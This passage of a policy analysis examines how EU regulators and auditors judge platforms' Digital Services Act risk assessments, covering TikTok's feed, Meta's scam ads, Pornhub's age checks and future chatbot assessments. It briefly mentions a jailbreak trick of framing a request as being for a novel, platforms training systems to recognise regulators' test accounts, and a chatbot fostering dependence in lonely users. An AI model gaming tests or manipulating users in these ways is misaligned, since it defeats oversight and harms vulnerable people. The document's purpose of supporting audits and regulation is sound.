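Publication has at least made it possible to compare companies' risk assessments, audits and responses to audits. Tech Policy Press has built a library of these documents that an AI assistant can search and quote with page numbers. The search tool matches exact words, so it can miss a passage that uses a different term. Scott and Jahangir also caution that the documents themselves do not show whether companies are keeping people safe.

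### What an auditor can test

The audit under Article 37 is the first outside check on the ratings. Auditors begin with an audit risk analysis, in which they estimate where they could reach a wrong conclusion and plan their tests accordingly. They then reach a conclusion on each duty. Microsoft (2024) published documents on the audit risk analysis for Bing as an appendix to the audit report.

Some duties are easy to test. A platform must give users a reason when it removes their posts, so an auditor can draw 200 removals at random and check whether each user was given a reason. With risk assessment, an auditor can check that the company covered all four categories, consulted the people it says it consulted and kept its supporting documents. It's much harder to say whether "medium" was the right rating, because there may be no clear test for it in either the DSA or the company's own scale.

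An overall audit opinion can also obscure how many of its duties a company met. Google (2025) reported that it had complied in all material respects with 94% of the duties its auditor examined. The overall opinion on each of its services was still negative, because EU audit rules require a negative opinion if a company fails on a single duty. Google objects that this "binary standard" treats an isolated event or a paperwork fault the same as a complete failure to comply.

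Readers need the auditor's conclusion on each duty and the reasons for it. Google is right that the overall label conveys little, since a company that failed on half of its duties would get the same one. The 94% figure isn't a good summary either, because it counts every duty equally, so a missing entry in an advertising database would lower it as much as a failure to assess dangers to children.

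Pornhub's audit shows that an auditor can reject a company's reasoning. In its 2026 risk assessment, Pornhub again refused to check the age of all its visitors, arguing that such checks would push people towards less safe sites and endanger adults' privacy. Its auditor, FTI Consulting, did not accept this and rated Pornhub non-compliant on the protection of minors for the second year in a row, according to Scott and Jahangir. Some visitors probably would go elsewhere, but Pornhub's arguments concern the side effects of age checks and do not show that children are safe without them. The second negative rating also shows the limits of an audit, since FTI can publish its disagreement but only the Commission can impose a fine.

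Auditing an AI model's behaviour is harder than checking removals. Because a chatbot's answers vary, an auditor who repeats a company's test will not get exactly the same result. The company may also use several models during the year the audit covers, and an auditor who starts testing in the last month will see only the newest. Companies could help by keeping each old version and letting the auditor run the same prompts on all of them.

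It is also hard to decide how many failures are too many. If a chatbot gives dangerous advice in 0.2% of tests, the auditor has no official limit to judge that against. The easiest solution is to check whether the company followed its own procedure, but a company with a lax procedure would pass. An auditor could instead ask the company to set and justify a limit before testing begins, and then publish both the limit and the result. The limit might still be too generous, but regulators and researchers could then dispute a specific figure.

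### What the Commission finds inadequate

The European Commission's recent cases are the closest thing to an official standard for risk assessments. On 6 November 2026 it published preliminary findings on TikTok's "For You" feed, which recommends more of whatever a person has watched. According to *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach*, endlessly repeated videos about sadness, isolation or body image can harm mental health, especially that of minors and vulnerable adults. The findings cover TikTok's assessment of this risk and its measures against it.

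TikTok wrote in its 2025 report that repeated viewing could affect well-being even when every video complied with its rules. But Isola points out that TikTok gave a single set of ratings to a broad category, "Online Engagement Risks", which also includes long hours on the app, dangerous challenges and comparing oneself with others. TikTok rated the category's severity as medium-high and its probability as likely, which resulted in a medium-high inherent risk and, after mitigation, a medium residual risk. Isola found little information on how often the feed repeats a theme or whether the videos become more extreme.

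TikTok's main measure is "dispersion", which spaces out videos on the same sensitive theme. TikTok supported the medium residual rating by citing removals of videos that broke its rules on self-harm and dangerous challenges. As Isola explains, one cannot tell from these figures whether dispersion works, because dispersion applies to videos that TikTok allows. Even if TikTok removed every forbidden video, it could still show a depressed teenager many permitted videos on the same theme in a row.

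Commission officials told journalists that they had tested TikTok's feed themselves, analysing about 20,000 videos with help from psychologists, psychiatrists and experts in system design (Martin, 2026, *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'*). They deliberately chose videos that were legal and within TikTok's rules. They concluded that dispersion was ineffective, that refreshing the feed helped only briefly, and that the "not interested" button stopped working after a while. They also had internal documents and data from the company, but said they did not need the exact algorithm.

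TikTok may have had better evidence on dispersion than it put in its report. Martin cites Bloomberg's account of an internal review, according to which TikTok had kept a control group of about 10% of its users without design changes meant to reduce repeated exposure. The group included Chase Nasca, an American 16-year-old who took his own life in 2022. Comparing the control group with other users could show how much the changes reduced repetition. Such experiments need independent ethical review, particularly when a company already has reason to think that a safeguard protects children.

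The European Commission's December 2026 findings on scam advertisements at Meta follow the same pattern. Meta had named the risk but, in the Commission's preliminary view, had not properly assessed it or examined particular tactics such as AI-made impersonations. The Commission found that Facebook and Instagram had shown millions of deceptive advertisements billions of times in the EU, and faulted Meta for lacking adequate measures to detect the fake accounts that post them in bulk. It took the lack of change over four annual reports as evidence that the company did not learn from experience.

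### The companies' answers

*The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports TikTok's response to the Commission's earlier findings, from February 2026, on infinite scroll and autoplay. A spokesperson called them "categorically false and entirely meritless" and promised to challenge them by every available means. TikTok did not immediately comment on the November findings. Both TikTok and Meta can still contest the findings before the Commission decides.

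X argues more generally in its 2025 report that the link between harmful messages and offline events is complex, and that causes are difficult to establish. It adds that reducing every risk to a negligible level may be impossible without unnecessary restrictions on users. Both points are reasonable, but they do not answer the Commission's objections to TikTok and Meta. A company does not need to prove that videos cause depression to test whether its "not interested" button still works after a week. It can also count the scam advertisements that get past its filters, even if it cannot promise to stop them all.

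Companies have a better complaint about the secrecy of the Commission's tests. Officials said they keep their methods confidential so that platforms cannot design their products to pass, and a company could indeed train its feed to recognise test accounts. But a company that does not know how the regulator measures repetition cannot check in advance whether it has done enough. The Commission could publish what it measures, such as the longest run of videos on one sensitive theme, and keep only the test accounts secret.

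### The same standard for a chatbot

OpenAI's first assessment of ChatGPT is due in January 2027. The table shows how four of the Commission's objections would apply to invented statements a chatbot provider might make.

| The Commission's objection | A weak statement about a chatbot | Better evidence |
|---|---|---|
| TikTok named the risk of repetition but did not properly analyse it | "Some users may become attached to the chatbot." | How memory, an affectionate tone and follow-up questions change the time people spend with it |
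| TikTok's tools for users soon stopped helping | "We remind users to take breaks." | Whether people still take a break after the twentieth reminder |
| Meta did not examine scammers' particular tactics | "Some users may try to avoid our filters." | How often common tricks succeed, such as saying that a request is for a novel |
| Meta's risk stayed much the same for four years | "The residual risk remains medium." | The target set last year, the result, and what the provider will change |

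In the TikTok case, the Commission objected to the combined effect of videos that did not break TikTok's rules. This also weakens a defence that chatbot providers might use, that no reply to a lonely user broke their safety rules. A provider therefore has to examine how months of friendly replies affect a person, even if a reviewer would approve each reply.

The argument is stronger for a chatbot in one respect. TikTok selects videos that other people made, whereas a chatbot provider trains the model that writes the replies. If users become dependent because the chatbot keeps telling them that nobody else understands them, the provider cannot blame outside creators.

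Testing would be harder, though. Officials could watch TikTok's feed respond to test accounts, and they could have fictional users talk to a chatbot for several weeks. They could vary one feature at a time, such as memory, and check whether the chatbot encourages an isolated user to see friends or to keep talking. These tests could reveal a fault without access to the model, but not how many real people have such conversations, so the Commission would also need to demand usage data from the provider. It would also have to work faster than it did on TikTok, where officials said they had spent two and a half years building their methods.
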